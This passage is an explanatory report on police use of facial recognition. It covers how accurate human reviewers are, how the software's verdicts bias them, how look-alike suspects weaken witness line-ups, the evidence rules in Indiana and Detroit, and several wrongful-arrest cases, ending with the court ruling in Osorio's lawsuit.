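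Some training does seem to help. Novices who spend six minutes learning to focus on ears and on marks such as scars and freckles become about 6% more accurate, which is around half the experts' advantage. This is encouraging for the feature-by-feature method that OSAC recommends, although OSAC has much longer training in mind.

It is hard to know which of the passport groups police reviewers resemble. A unit that gives its staff long supervised training and tests them regularly might come close to the examiners. The two-day course in Scotland seems closer to the review staff's preparation.

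### Blurred pictures

A still from a shop camera may not show the ears and freckles a reviewer needs to compare. Merino and colleagues tested how quickly people lose the ability to compare faces as image resolution falls. They showed 320 pairs of booking photographs to 100 untrained people, who had 15 seconds for each pair. One photograph in each pair was sharp. The researchers had shrunk the other until the pupils were between 30 and 5 pixels apart, then enlarged it. They chose pairs of different people who looked alike and pairs in which the same person looked different.

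| Pixels between the pupils | Correct, same person | Correct, different people | Certainty | Software correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 54.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 44.0% | 57.4% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 29.0% | 42.7% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Overall accuracy fell from 66.2% at 30 pixels to 50.7% at 10 and 35.9% at 5. The last figure looks worse than guessing, probably because "unsure" didn't count as a correct answer and because the researchers had chosen misleading pairs. Certainty is the average of the answers when a definite yes or no counts as 1, a "probably" as 0.5 and "unsure" as 0. It hardly changed between 30 and 10 pixels, even though accuracy fell. People also answered a little faster at 10 pixels, perhaps because there was less to look at.

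This matters for the "lead only" rule, because a detective who asks the analyst how confident they are may learn very little. The last column also casts doubt on human review, because at resolutions down to 10 pixels, an ordinary research algorithm was right far more often than the people who would in practice check its work. But the software was therefore right about most of the different-person pairs, so the experiment measured how well people compare faces more than how well they correct the software's mistakes.

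Training doesn't make up for a poor image. Merino and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Norell and colleagues in which 17 forensic experts compared studio photographs with surveillance images. The experts were right in 94–99% of cases with the best images and 45–54% with the worst, which is a strong reason to let examiners refuse poor ones. Poor images also make software less accurate, although Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, found with synthetic faces that blur and low resolution mainly made it miss true matches.

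### When the software has already given an answer

The volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues judged each pair without help. A reviewer in a police unit knows that the software picked every candidate on the list for resembling the culprit, and may also see a rank and a score. Automation bias could lead the reviewer to accept a face they would otherwise reject.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, measured the effect with passport gates in mind. In each of three experiments, 30 students looked at 210 pairs of faces, nearly all of which showed the same person twice. An on-screen label marked each pair as "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved".

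In the first experiment, the researchers told the students to ignore the labels. On pairs of different people, the students were right 69% of the time when the label was correct and 61% when it wrongly read "same". In the second, the researchers warned the students that some labels were wrong and told them to check each pair carefully, which is roughly what reviewers are supposed to do under police policies. Accuracy on the different-person pairs was 70% with a correct label, 69% with an unresolved one and 48% with a wrong one. Compared with an unresolved label, a wrong one raised false acceptances from about 31% to 52%, while a correct one hardly helped.

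In the third experiment, the students first completed two rounds in which every label was correct. In the final round, some labels were wrong, and accuracy on different-person pairs was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a correct one. This is worrying because people who work with good software have good reason to trust it. The exact size of these effects is uncertain because each student saw only three different-person pairs with a wrong label in each of the first two experiments, and only one in the final round of the third.

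An algorithm's verdict seems to influence reviewers more when the face is harder to see. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, people were right about 79–81% of the time with uncovered faces, whichever verdict the algorithm had given. With masks, accuracy fell to 63–70%, and the algorithm's verdict had more effect on their answers. A blurred still might have the same effect as a mask, since it also gives the reviewer less detail to compare. The steady accuracy with uncovered faces doesn't rule out an influence there. If a verdict of "same" makes people more likely to accept both true and false matches, the gain on true matches and the loss on false ones can cancel out in the average.

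A human checker can make a good system less accurate. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, gave people a simulated system's answers to help them compare faces. People improved with this help, but they remained less accurate than the system alone and often failed to correct its errors. Police still can't leave out the human, because a search with no threshold returns a list of candidates that someone has to judge.

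The evidence on similarity scores is less clear. Naser and colleagues showed some volunteers a percentage beside each face, and told some of that group to ignore it. Overall, the percentages made no significant difference. When faces appeared one at a time and the right person was absent, false alarms rose from 24% without percentages to 44% with them, and to 52% among people told to ignore them. In the grid layout, false alarms didn't rise. With 20 people in each group, this difference between layouts could be due to chance. These results give police little basis for deciding whether to hide the scores, an option suggested in American federal guidance.

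People and algorithms work well together when each assesses the faces separately and someone then combines the assessments. This approach gave the best results in the comparison that Route Fifty described. In police searches, the software usually runs first and the reviewer sees only the candidates it selects. A police unit could still make the reviewer's judgement more independent by shuffling the candidates and hiding their scores.

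The same problem arises when one reviewer checks another. Fysh and Bindemann cite earlier experiments in which people were more likely to accept mismatched faces when another person had led them to believe the faces matched. A colleague's signature on a lead report may have the same effect as the label that wrongly read "same".

### One reviewer or two

The chance that an accepted candidate is the culprit depends on the reviewer's error rates and on how likely the candidate was to be the culprit before the review. Suppose police review 1,000 candidates, each from a different search, and one candidate in five is the culprit. Suppose also that the reviewer performs like the volunteers at the highest security setting, with a hit rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 21%.

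The reviewer accepts 134 of the 200 culprits and 168 of the 800 innocent people. Detectives therefore receive 302 names, and the chance that an accepted candidate is the culprit is 44%. The review still helps, because without it detectives would have received all 1,000 names, including the 632 innocent people the reviewer cleared.

Suppose a second person also reviews every candidate, and police act only if both reviewers accept. If their judgements are independent, they both accept about 90 culprits (200 × 0.67 × 0.67) and about 35 innocent people (800 × 0.21 × 0.21). The chance that an accepted candidate is the culprit rises to 72%, but police miss about 110 of the 200 culprits, compared with 66 when one person decides.

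If the second reviewer copies the first, the same 302 names go forward and the chance stays at 44%, though the report now has two signatures and may look more convincing. The 72% is close to the best that a real pair of reviewers with these error rates could do.

The same calculation is easier to repeat in terms of odds:

odds after review = odds before review × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here the odds before review are 1 to 4. One reviewer multiplies them by 0.67 ÷ 0.21, or about 3.2, which gives odds of 0.8 to 1, a probability of 44%. A second independent reviewer multiplies the odds by 3.2 again. With the 8.5% false-alarm rate from the lowest security setting, a single reviewer would multiply the odds by nearly 8.

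The assumption that one candidate in five is the culprit matters as much as the reviewer does:

| Candidates who are the culprit | Accepted by one reviewer: chance of being the culprit | Accepted by two independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 76% | 91% |
| 1 in 5 | 44% | 72% |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 35% |

Police don't know which row applies to them, because they don't know how often the culprit is in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) offers a way to estimate whether the culprit is in the gallery for a single search. It looks at whether the candidate's other photographs came up too, which a careful detective could also check in Detroit's lead report. The researchers trained a classifier on this pattern and tested it with four face-matching algorithms, including on images they had blurred or shrunk. The classifier could predict whether the person sought was in the gallery,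 with similar accuracy across demographic groups.

The example is also simplified because its two rates come from separate pairs of good photographs, whereas the reviewer of a real list compares candidates with one another before choosing. A trained examiner working from a clear image could do much better than 67% and 21%. A novice working with a poor image and a gallery of millions would probably do worse.

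### Nobody has measured police units on their own cases

No published study reports a police unit's error rate on its real searches. No experiment has tested trained police reviewers using surveillance stills, long candidate lists from a national gallery and the software's scores. The passport experiments come closest in their candidate lists and staff, but they used passport photographs. The experts who struggled with surveillance images were comparing pairs rather than choosing from a list. The error rates from these studies can't be multiplied to give an overall rate, because a reviewer who is bad at one task may be bad at the others for the same reason.

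Police records, as they stand, don't show how often reviewers catch false matches. A detective may drop a lead because the candidate was innocent or because there wasn't enough evidence against the right person. If an analyst rejects every candidate a search returns, nobody normally finds out whether the culprit was among them. Even an arrest doesn't establish that the match was correct, and a count of known wrongful arrests leaves out every false match that someone caught before an arrest or that nobody noticed.

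How often true matches occur may also change how people behave. The right face was on half the lists in the passport experiment, but White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. They also cite evidence that people often overlook things they rarely encounter. A police reviewer who almost never finds a match might start to miss real ones, while one whose choices nearly always seem to be confirmed could become too ready to accept the next candidate.

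White and colleagues suggested slipping known matches into the lists that staff review during ordinary work. A police unit could do the same with stills of volunteers whose photographs it had added to the gallery. It would also need to run searches for volunteers who were not in the gallery, because in those searches every candidate is the wrong person. Supervisors would then know how often reviewers accept a false match.

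## Can a witness line-up correct a false match?

Suppose the analyst has chosen the wrong man. The detective puts the man's photograph in a line-up with five others and shows it to the shop assistant who saw the razor thief. This seems like a good check because the assistant saw the thief in person and knows nothing about the search. If the assistant picks the same man, the result can be mistaken for three separate identifications by the software, the analyst and the witness.

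The line-up includes five innocent people, called fillers, to expose guessing. If police suspect a man because he once worked at the shop, there is no reason for him to look more like the thief than the fillers do. A witness who guesses will then choose a filler five times in six, and police will know the witness is wrong.

A face search removes much of the protection that a line-up normally gives an innocent suspect. The software selects him because he looks like the thief, while an officer may have chosen the fillers only to fit the witness's description. A description like "thirties, short beard" fits thousands of men, most of whom look much less like the thief than the best match from a gallery of millions. Even a witness who remembers the thief well may therefore pick the innocent suspect because of the same resemblance that led the software to select him.

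Better software doesn't solve the problem, as Lerer (2025) argued for New Jersey's public defender in *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae*. Even an accurate search returns someone who resembles the culprit, and if the fillers didn't come from the search, that person will be the closest look-alike in the line-up. The ACLU (2024) says that following a face search with a photo line-up "essentially creates a rigged lineup". Officers can get this result even when they follow every line-up rule in good faith, so "rigged" is a strong word.

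Argueta and colleagues cite the wrongful arrests of nine people, including Robert Williams, Porcha Woodruff, Robert Dillon and Jalil Richardson, in which a witness chose the wrong person from such a line-up.

### An experiment with 104 students

The same researchers measured the effect in a study of 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. For each of their eight stand-in culprits, they took the top-ranked innocent person from each gallery (500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images) and put that person in a line-up as the suspect. Each culprit had his own five fillers, who stayed the same whichever gallery the suspect came from. The fillers were moderately good look-alikes, ranked 21st to 25th for similarity to the culprit among the eligible faces in the 5,000-image gallery.

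Each student did six line-ups, each for a different culprit. The student first studied a photograph of the culprit, then sorted eight more photographs by whether they showed him, and had to get them all right before continuing. After a minute's break, the student saw the line-up one photograph at a time and said yes or no to each. Students could switch their choice to a later face but not an earlier one. Some of the line-ups contained the real culprit.

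| Suspect in the line-up | Students chose the suspect | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Look-alike from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Look-alike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Look-alike from about 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

With the two smaller galleries, the line-up worked roughly as it should. Students chose the innocent suspect only slightly more often than the average filler, whom they chose 6–7% of the time. With the largest gallery, they chose the innocent suspect 20.2% of the time and the average filler 8.5% of the time, so the fillers protected him much less. Students were also more willing to choose someone, doing so in 62.5% of these line-ups, which is not significantly different from the 69.6% when the culprit was present.

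The 20.2% is 21 choices in 104 line-ups, and it is based on only six innocent faces, all Black men. If one or two happened to look almost identical to the culprit, they could account for much of the increase. Two of the culprits in that part of the experiment were also new.

Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make people more confident in their mistakes, but their evidence for this is weaker. Among students who chose someone, average confidence was 6.2 out of 10 with the largest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 5.8 with the smallest. Only the difference between the largest and middle galleries was statistically significant. These averages also include students who chose fillers, so they don't isolate confidence in the innocent suspect. When the real culprit was in the line-up, average confidence was 7.5, so confidence was still of some use in judging whether a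 choice was correct.

The students viewed clear photographs for several minutes and then waited one minute, while the shop assistant may have glimpsed the thief weeks ago. A weaker memory would probably make it harder to reject a look-alike. But the researchers searched with good photographs, and a search with a blurred still may return someone who looks less like the culprit in real life.

The experiment also left out the human reviewer, since the suspect was always the software's first choice. Argueta and colleagues doubt that a reviewer would change the overall conclusion, because all the top candidates from a large gallery tend to look like the culprit. But a reviewer could spare innocent people the line-up by rejecting false matches. The false matches that get through, however, are probably the ones most likely to fool a witness, because they have already fooled someone who had time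 to compare the photographs.

### How much a witness's choice adds

The results give a rough idea of how much weight a witness's choice deserves. Students chose the real culprit 54.9% of the time and the look-alike from the largest gallery 20.2% of the time. A choice therefore multiplies the odds that the suspect is the culprit by about 2.7 (0.549 ÷ 0.202). With a look-alike from the smallest gallery, the figure is about 6.7.

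| Chance that the suspect is the culprit before the line-up | After the witness chooses him, 500-image gallery | After the witness chooses him, 24,000-image gallery |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63% | 40% |
| 44% | 84% | 68% |
| 80% | 96% | 92% |

The 44% comes from the earlier example of a candidate whom one reviewer had accepted. If the witness then chooses him, there is still nearly a one-in-three chance that he is innocent, even though the software, the reviewer and the witness have all selected him. The chance is probably higher in a police search, because police galleries are far larger than 24,000 images and the calculation assumes that a face that fooled the reviewer is no more likely than any other to fool the witness.

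The table also shows that what police know before the line-up matters more than the size of the gallery. A detective can learn something useful from the line-up if there is already good evidence against the suspect, but can't rely on the witness to make up for a lack of evidence beyond the face match.

Well before this experiment, the American Psychological Association's 2020 guidelines on eyewitness identification said police should have "evidence-based grounds" to suspect someone of the specific crime before putting them in a line-up. Lerer's brief quotes the reasoning of the psychologist Gary Wells, the lead author, and his co-authors. Any line-up without the culprit puts an innocent suspect at some risk, so holding fewer such line-ups is one way to reduce wrongful convictions. They found it unclear why so many investigators seemed unconcerned about this, and suggested that investigators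 may assume a witness would only pick someone they remembered committing the crime. But the Notre Dame students chose somebody in at least 40% of the line-ups that didn't contain the culprit.

It is debatable whether a face match could count as evidence-based grounds. A good match does make a person more likely to be the culprit than a random member of the public. But the match is evidence only of resemblance, and the line-up then tests resemblance again.

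### Rules that require evidence first

Indiana law bars police from holding a line-up after they have used facial recognition to identify a suspect, unless they have other evidence against that person. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025), not in 2026 as Argueta and colleagues write.

Argueta and colleagues argue that such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests had it been in force elsewhere. That is plausible if police take the requirement seriously, but the wording is loose. The Indiana General Assembly's *Indiana 2025 SB0141 Comm Sub* (2025), a committee version of the bill, requires only other evidence "to support a belief" that the suspect committed the crime. That section sets no standard for how strong the evidence must be. A detective might cite an old shoplifting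 conviction, or even argue that the analyst's opinion counts as other evidence because an analyst isn't software.

Indiana's law also requires investigators to tell witnesses that the culprit may not be in the line-up and to record how confident each witness is, according to The Indiana Lawyer. Fillers must resemble the witness's description of the culprit, and the Innocence Project's *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill* adds that the suspect should not noticeably stand out. These rules are sensible for any line-up, but a filler chosen to fit a brief description is still unlikely to look as much like the culprit as a suspect found by a face search.

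Police could instead take the fillers from the same candidate list, so that all six people were look-alikes. An innocent suspect would then be much less likely to be picked. But if the suspect is the thief, the witness may be unable to tell him from the others. Detroit's line-up rules advise against using images from facial recognition, or twins, as fillers.

Those rules are part of the settlement that ended Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. White (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, that the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000. The city did not admit liability.

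Under the agreement, filed with the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, a supervisor must ensure before any photo line-up that reliable, independent evidence points to the suspect. A face match alone doesn't qualify. This is stricter than Indiana's wording because the evidence must be both reliable and independent.

Detroit also limits line-ups to witnesses who saw the culprit in person. That would have excluded the "witness" in Williams's case, who had only watched the security footage, according to the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae*. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect must show the photographs one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness that police used facial recognition. These precautions stop an officer from steering the witness, but they don't change how much the suspect looks like the culprit. The students in the experiment also saw the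 faces one at a time.

The line-up can't include the photograph from the face search either, but it can include a different photograph of the same person, so this rule may not help much. Woodruff's line-up used an old driving-licence picture instead of the booking photograph the search had returned, and the victim still chose her.

Detroit's main protection is its requirement for other evidence before a line-up as well as before an arrest. The rules don't clearly prevent a detective from using the same evidence at both stages, which may be a gap. This hardly matters if the evidence is strong, such as a phone record that puts the suspect in the shop, but a witness's choice may make weak evidence look stronger than it is.

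The settlement also required Detroit police to audit, within 180 days, arrests and warrants that followed face searches, going back to February 2017. If they found no independent evidence for an arrest or warrant, they had to notify the prosecutor. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the city may not propose weakening the new protections before then.

### Fewer searches in Detroit

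Detroit police ran 136 face searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The article attributes the fall partly to the settlement. That is probably right, but the number was already falling, and annual totals can't separate the settlement's effect from that of the earlier lawsuits and bad publicity. The rule limiting searches to serious crimes dates from 2019, so it doesn't explain the drop.

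Fewer searches should mean that police put fewer innocent people in line-ups because of a false match. A member of the city's police oversight board welcomed the drop and said that face searches should be a last resort. But the totals don't show whether the remaining searches are more accurate, or how many culprits police failed to identify because they didn't search. The totals may also leave out some searches that Detroit ran through the Michigan State Police.

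It is also hard to tell from Detroit how well the new line-up rules work. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, so the rules could have protected at most one new suspect that year.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the face

Rules like Detroit's depend on what counts as independent evidence. Maryland's law allows a face match to support probable cause only alongside "additional, independently obtained evidence". The ACLU of Maryland has asked the state police to make clear that a line-up held after a face search doesn't meet this requirement.

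Eurasia Review's opinion piece *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes taking the software's suggestion out of the case file and asking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime. This is a good test, but it can be read in two ways, and a dispute in New Jersey shows the difference.

Police in New Jersey were investigating a 2021 murder. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched footage from nearby and recognised a man, whom the informant knew by a nickname and an Instagram account. Police ran a facial recognition search on a photograph from the account and got the name Tybear Miles. Miles's sister, his ex-girlfriend and someone from the neighbourhood later recognised him in other footage. The case reached the New Jersey Supreme Court, which ruled in June 2026 that prosecutors must disclose details of the search.

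In a brief to the court, Wells argued that the search affected even these later identifications because it led police to focus on Miles, and that if it had returned someone else, the witnesses "would likely never have even been interviewed". Signorelli (2025), in *Letter in Lieu of Brief on Behalf of the State*, replied for the prosecutors that police could have found Miles without the search, because the informant had also supplied an address and described the girlfriend's car. The witnesses knew Miles, and they had looked at footage, not a photograph from the search. Signorelli wrote that the idea of the search causing a sister to misidentify her own brother "borders on absurdity".

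Wells asks how police came to speak to these witnesses, while Signorelli asks why anyone should believe them. If evidence is independent only when police would have found it without the facial recognition search, almost none will qualify, because a detective can't request phone records without a suspect's name. A more useful test is whether the evidence would still point to the suspect if he looked nothing like the culprit. A witness's choice from a line-up fails this test because it is based on the suspect's appearance.

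An officer's own comparison of the photographs does not correct a false match either. When New Jersey police wrongly arrested Nijeer Parks, the detective had compared Parks's identity card with a fake driving licence the shoplifter had left behind, and agreed that they showed the same person. But the software had already matched the two faces, so the detective was bound to see a resemblance. A witness had also confirmed that the licence photograph showed the shoplifter. This was evidence about the licence, but it did not connect Parks with the crime. An officer who had known the suspect for years and recognised him in the footage before the facial recognition search would be a much better witness.

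Clothing can pass the test, but it often adds little. If the razor thief wore a plain black hooded top, the suspect might own one, but so would many innocent men. A jacket with an unusual tear or a hand-painted design would be much stronger evidence. How the detective found the clothing also matters. A detective who scrolls through years of a suspect's photographs looking for a similar jacket may well find one, even if the suspect is innocent.

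Phone location is better still, because it has nothing to do with anyone's appearance. Its strength depends on how many innocent people would have been in the same place. Suppose the thief certainly had his phone with him, and one in 20 innocent candidates would have been near the shop that afternoon. Finding the suspect's phone there multiplies the odds by 20, which would raise the chance that he is the thief from 44% to 94%. If he lives across the road from the shop, his phone would probably have been nearby anyway, so the record adds almost nothing. A record that places the phone forty miles away points towards innocence, although he could have left it with someone else.

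A relative's recognition can also pass, even though it depends on the face, because a relative can recognise the suspect without the software's help. The test is whether the relative would have named the suspect without prompting. A sister who watches the original footage and says "that's my brother" provides new information. Her answer is worth less if an officer has already told her that police think it is him. If she sees only the custody photograph that the search returned, she confirms only whose photograph it is.

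Lerer notes that in the Miles case there was no record of what officers said to the witnesses before the witnesses recognised Miles. The footage they saw came from about 90 minutes and seven minutes before the murder, and none of them identified him as the shooter, according to Reason's *New Jersey Supreme Court Requires Transparency for Facial Recognition Evidence* (2026).

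## How has the review worked in real investigations?

For a false match to end in a wrongful arrest, a reviewer has to accept it and an investigator has to miss, or ignore, whatever would have disproved it. The known cases show roughly who did what. Much of the detail comes from lawsuits, so some of it is one side's account, and police dispute parts of it. These are seven of the better-documented cases:

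| Person arrested | Crime | Evidence besides the face match | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Shop theft, Detroit | Line-up choice by someone who had watched only the footage | About 30 hours |
| Porcha Woodruff | Carjacking, Detroit | Line-up choice by the victim | 10 hours |
| Robert Dillon | Trying to lure a child, Jacksonville Beach, Florida | Line-up choice by a restaurant manager | Overnight |
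| Jalil Richardson | Sale of a stolen car, Jacksonville, Florida | Line-up shown to the witness and the witness's brother | 86 days |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Attempted cheque fraud, Florence, Kentucky | The detective's own comparison of the pictures | About two weeks |
| Angela Lipps | Bank fraud, Fargo, North Dakota | Disputed | Nearly six months |
| Alvi Choudhury | Burglary, Milton Keynes, England | Officers' own comparison of the pictures | About 10 hours |

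Except in the disputed Lipps case, all the other evidence was someone's opinion about what the suspect looked like. Most of the suspects also lived far from the crime. Choudhury lived 100 miles from the burglary, Dillon about 300 miles from the restaurant and Richardson about 400 miles from the car sale. Osorio lived in Nebraska and Lipps in Tennessee.

### What police searched with

Williams's case is the Michigan shop theft described earlier, in which police rated the stills as poor and searched with one anyway.

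The picture in Dillon's case may have been worse. In November 2023 a man in a McDonald's repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer who came for the security footage used his phone to photograph it on the computer screen. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon's lawyers say they believe the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran its facial recognition search on those phone pictures, which showed the man's face at an angle and partly in shadow. Police could have exported a frame from the video. The restaurant's manager had also told them the man was a regular customer, so older footage might have shown his face more clearly. The complaint alleges the detective never looked for any.

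In Lipps's case, police searched with a picture that may not have shown the culprit. In the spring of 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks around Fargo. An investigator in the neighbouring city of West Fargo ran the photograph on one of the fake cards through facial recognition software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Fargo's detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with the banks' surveillance photographs, their police chief at the time later said in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. He pointed out that the face on a fake card need not be the face of the person carrying it. If the forger had copied Lipps's picture from the internet, the software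 would have matched the face on the card correctly without identifying the person who took the money.

It is hard to say whether the software failed in the other cases, because it should put a look-alike at the top of the list when the culprit isn't in the gallery. It would more clearly have failed if it ranked an innocent person above a culprit who was in the gallery, but nobody can check that without knowing who the culprit was.

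The software is more suspect in Choudhury's case. He is British Asian, and the National Physical Laboratory found the national database's software much more likely to return false matches for Asian people than for white people. According to the magazine Prospect, Thames Valley Police, the force that wanted him, wrote to him that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

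### Who chose the suspect

The best evidence of a reviewer's mistake comes from Williams's case, in which the analyst chose the ninth of one algorithm's 243 candidates rather than just accepting its top suggestion. Under police policies, reviewers are supposed to use their own judgement in this way, but here that judgement was wrong. The software may still have influenced the choice, since such a long list could encourage a reviewer to assume that the thief must be on it.

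In Dillon's case, it isn't clear that anyone reviewed the candidates properly. The detective had circulated the pictures to nearby agencies, and a sergeant at the sheriff's office ran the search and emailed him the result. In his notes, the detective described it as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The figure was presumably a similarity score, not a probability. The ACLU alleges that no colleague checked the result before the sergeant sent it, and that the email left out the number of candidates, their scores, and any warning that the result was only a lead.

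Osorio's case had no separate reviewer. In August 2024 a man showed a Texas driving licence at a bank in Florence and tried to cash a cheque. The cashier thought the licence was fake and refused. The detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a clear still from the bank's cameras through facial recognition software. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, a detailed account of the later court ruling, says the software linked the still to a booking photograph of Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. Kilmer concluded that the profile was Osorio's, for reasons the record doesn't give.

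Kilmer then swore that he had compared the booking photograph with the video and that the two men matched. But according to the ruling, the pictures in the court file show two men with little in common except that both were Black and had facial hair. Their heads, haircuts, features and skin tones were different. Even a quick feature-by-feature comparison should have ruled Osorio out, so either Kilmer hardly looked or the software's result strongly influenced him.

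Officers also compared the images before Choudhury's arrest in January 2026, and Thames Valley Police cited their assessment when it denied racial profiling. When officers from the force interviewed Choudhury, he asked whether the man in the picture looked like him, and he says they laughed at how little the two looked alike. The earlier officers may have seen a match because they compared the burglar with a custody photograph from 2021, when Choudhury was about 21, or because they expected one. The force treated its officers' assessment as separate from the software's, but that assessment had the same weakness as the detective's comparison in the Parks case.

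### What a few checks would have found

In three of the cases, ordinary records led prosecutors to drop the charges. Richardson's timesheets showed that he was at work when someone sold the stolen car in Jacksonville. Osorio proved that he was working in Nebraska on the day of the attempted fraud, and Lipps's bank records supported her account that she was in Tennessee. The defence produced this evidence after each arrest, although police might have obtained much of it beforehand.

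A call to a suspect's employer may damage an innocent person's reputation or warn a guilty one, which is a reason to wait. That doesn't explain Dillon's case, because the detective telephoned Dillon himself on the day he received the match. Dillon recalls saying he lived in Fort Myers and had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway. He also described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The detective replied that he was convinced it was Dillon, according to the complaint, and left the call out of his file.

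He did make one check, asking for licence-plate camera records for Dillon's two vehicles. The cameras hadn't recorded either vehicle in the county on the day of the crime or the days on either side of it. This was only modest evidence in Dillon's favour, since he could have come in another car. The manager's statement that the man was a regular customer was a much bigger problem for the case against Dillon.

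The arithmetic from the last two sections shows roughly how much that should have mattered. In the earlier example, a suspect chosen by one reviewer and then by a witness had about a 68% chance of being the culprit. Suppose 40% of the look-alikes in Florida live at least 300 miles from the restaurant, but only 0.4% of its regular customers do. Learning the suspect's address then divides the odds that he is the culprit by 100, which lowers the chance to about 2%. These percentages are guesses, and the manager could have been wrong about the man being a regular. But her choice from the line-up depended on having seen him before, so if she was wrong about that, her choice was weaker evidence too.

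The manager wrote that she was "100%" sure of her choice. She had been busy that night and hadn't seen or heard all of the man's exchange with the girl. Police never showed the girl the photographs. The detective did nothing more on the case for six months, then asked for a warrant in July 2024. The judge signed it on 1 August. The complaint says his application included the 93% match and the line-up but left out the phone call, the plate search, Dillon's address and the manager's remark about a regular customer. Without these, the judge could not have spotted the contradiction. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months after the arrest.

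The evidence in Woodruff's case was more mixed. The carjacking victim had met the culprits and picked her from the line-up, so the detective had some reason to believe the match. But Woodruff was eight months pregnant. An officer who visited her before seeking a warrant would have noticed, and could have asked the victim about it.

Police in Fargo and neighbouring West Fargo had the same match to Lipps but handled it differently. West Fargo police followed the lead-only rule and decided not to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, according to her lawsuit, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The suit also says that Lipps has a neck tattoo that the woman in the footage lacked. Lipps spent six months in custody, but Gulf News reports that part of her time in a Tennessee jail also involved unrelated probation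 violations.

### The ruling in Osorio's case

On 6 November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, allowed Osorio's lawsuit against Kilmer to continue. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for an arrest, and in Meredith's view a detective can't leave the assessment of probable cause to software.

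Kilmer had a warrant, which normally protects an officer from a claim of false arrest. That protection does not apply if the officer obtained the warrant with statements that he knew were false or misleading, or that he made with reckless disregard for the truth. The court must also find that the rest of the application would not have been enough to justify the warrant without those statements.

Kilmer wrote in his application that he had found Osorio's photograph using "investigative tools", without mentioning facial recognition. The application described the crime but, apart from that phrase and the claim that the pictures matched, gave no reason to connect Osorio with it. Diario Judicial reports that under the department's own policy, a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Meredith thought the policy should have put Kilmer on notice.

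Kilmer relied on *Snyder v. United States*, an earlier appeal decision that an officer doesn't make a false arrest merely by failing to verify information. Meredith said the decision didn't help Kilmer because nobody in *Snyder* had accused the officer of misleading a judge, and because the unverified information came from an FBI file, which Meredith considered very different from an unchecked AI result.

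Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they broke a rule that was already clearly established. He argued that no earlier case had held that relying only on facial recognition was unconstitutional. Meredith found the rule in older decisions about unreliable evidence and recklessly false statements, and added that some violations are so obvious that no earlier case is needed. He imagined a detective who walks down a street asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by robbed a bank. When the answer is yes, the detective applies for a warrant and tells the judge that he used "investigative tools".

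The comparison understates the software's reliability. The software does far better than chance, and Meredith accepted that it is probably more reliable than the toy. The comparison is more useful as an argument about the warrant, because a judge who reads only "investigative tools" can't tell how reliable those tools were.

Kilmer had asked for judgment on the pleadings, which would have ended the case before the two sides exchanged evidence. A judge deciding such a request must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he could still get immunity if the evidence shows that he did more than Osorio alleges. Meredith gave him 14 days to answer an amended complaint and set a hearing on the timetable for 19 November. The ruling doesn't bind other judges because it is a trial court's decision.

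It also leaves open whether a human comparison can count as corroboration. Kilmer swore that he had made one, but on the facts alleged he used no independent judgement, and the two men looked so different that his claim carried little weight. A detective who honestly compared the pictures and found a close resemblance would be in a stronger position, though the resemblance would be weak evidence. A detective who received the name from a trained analyst in another agency would also be in a stronger position, since he could argue that this was more like relying on the FBI.

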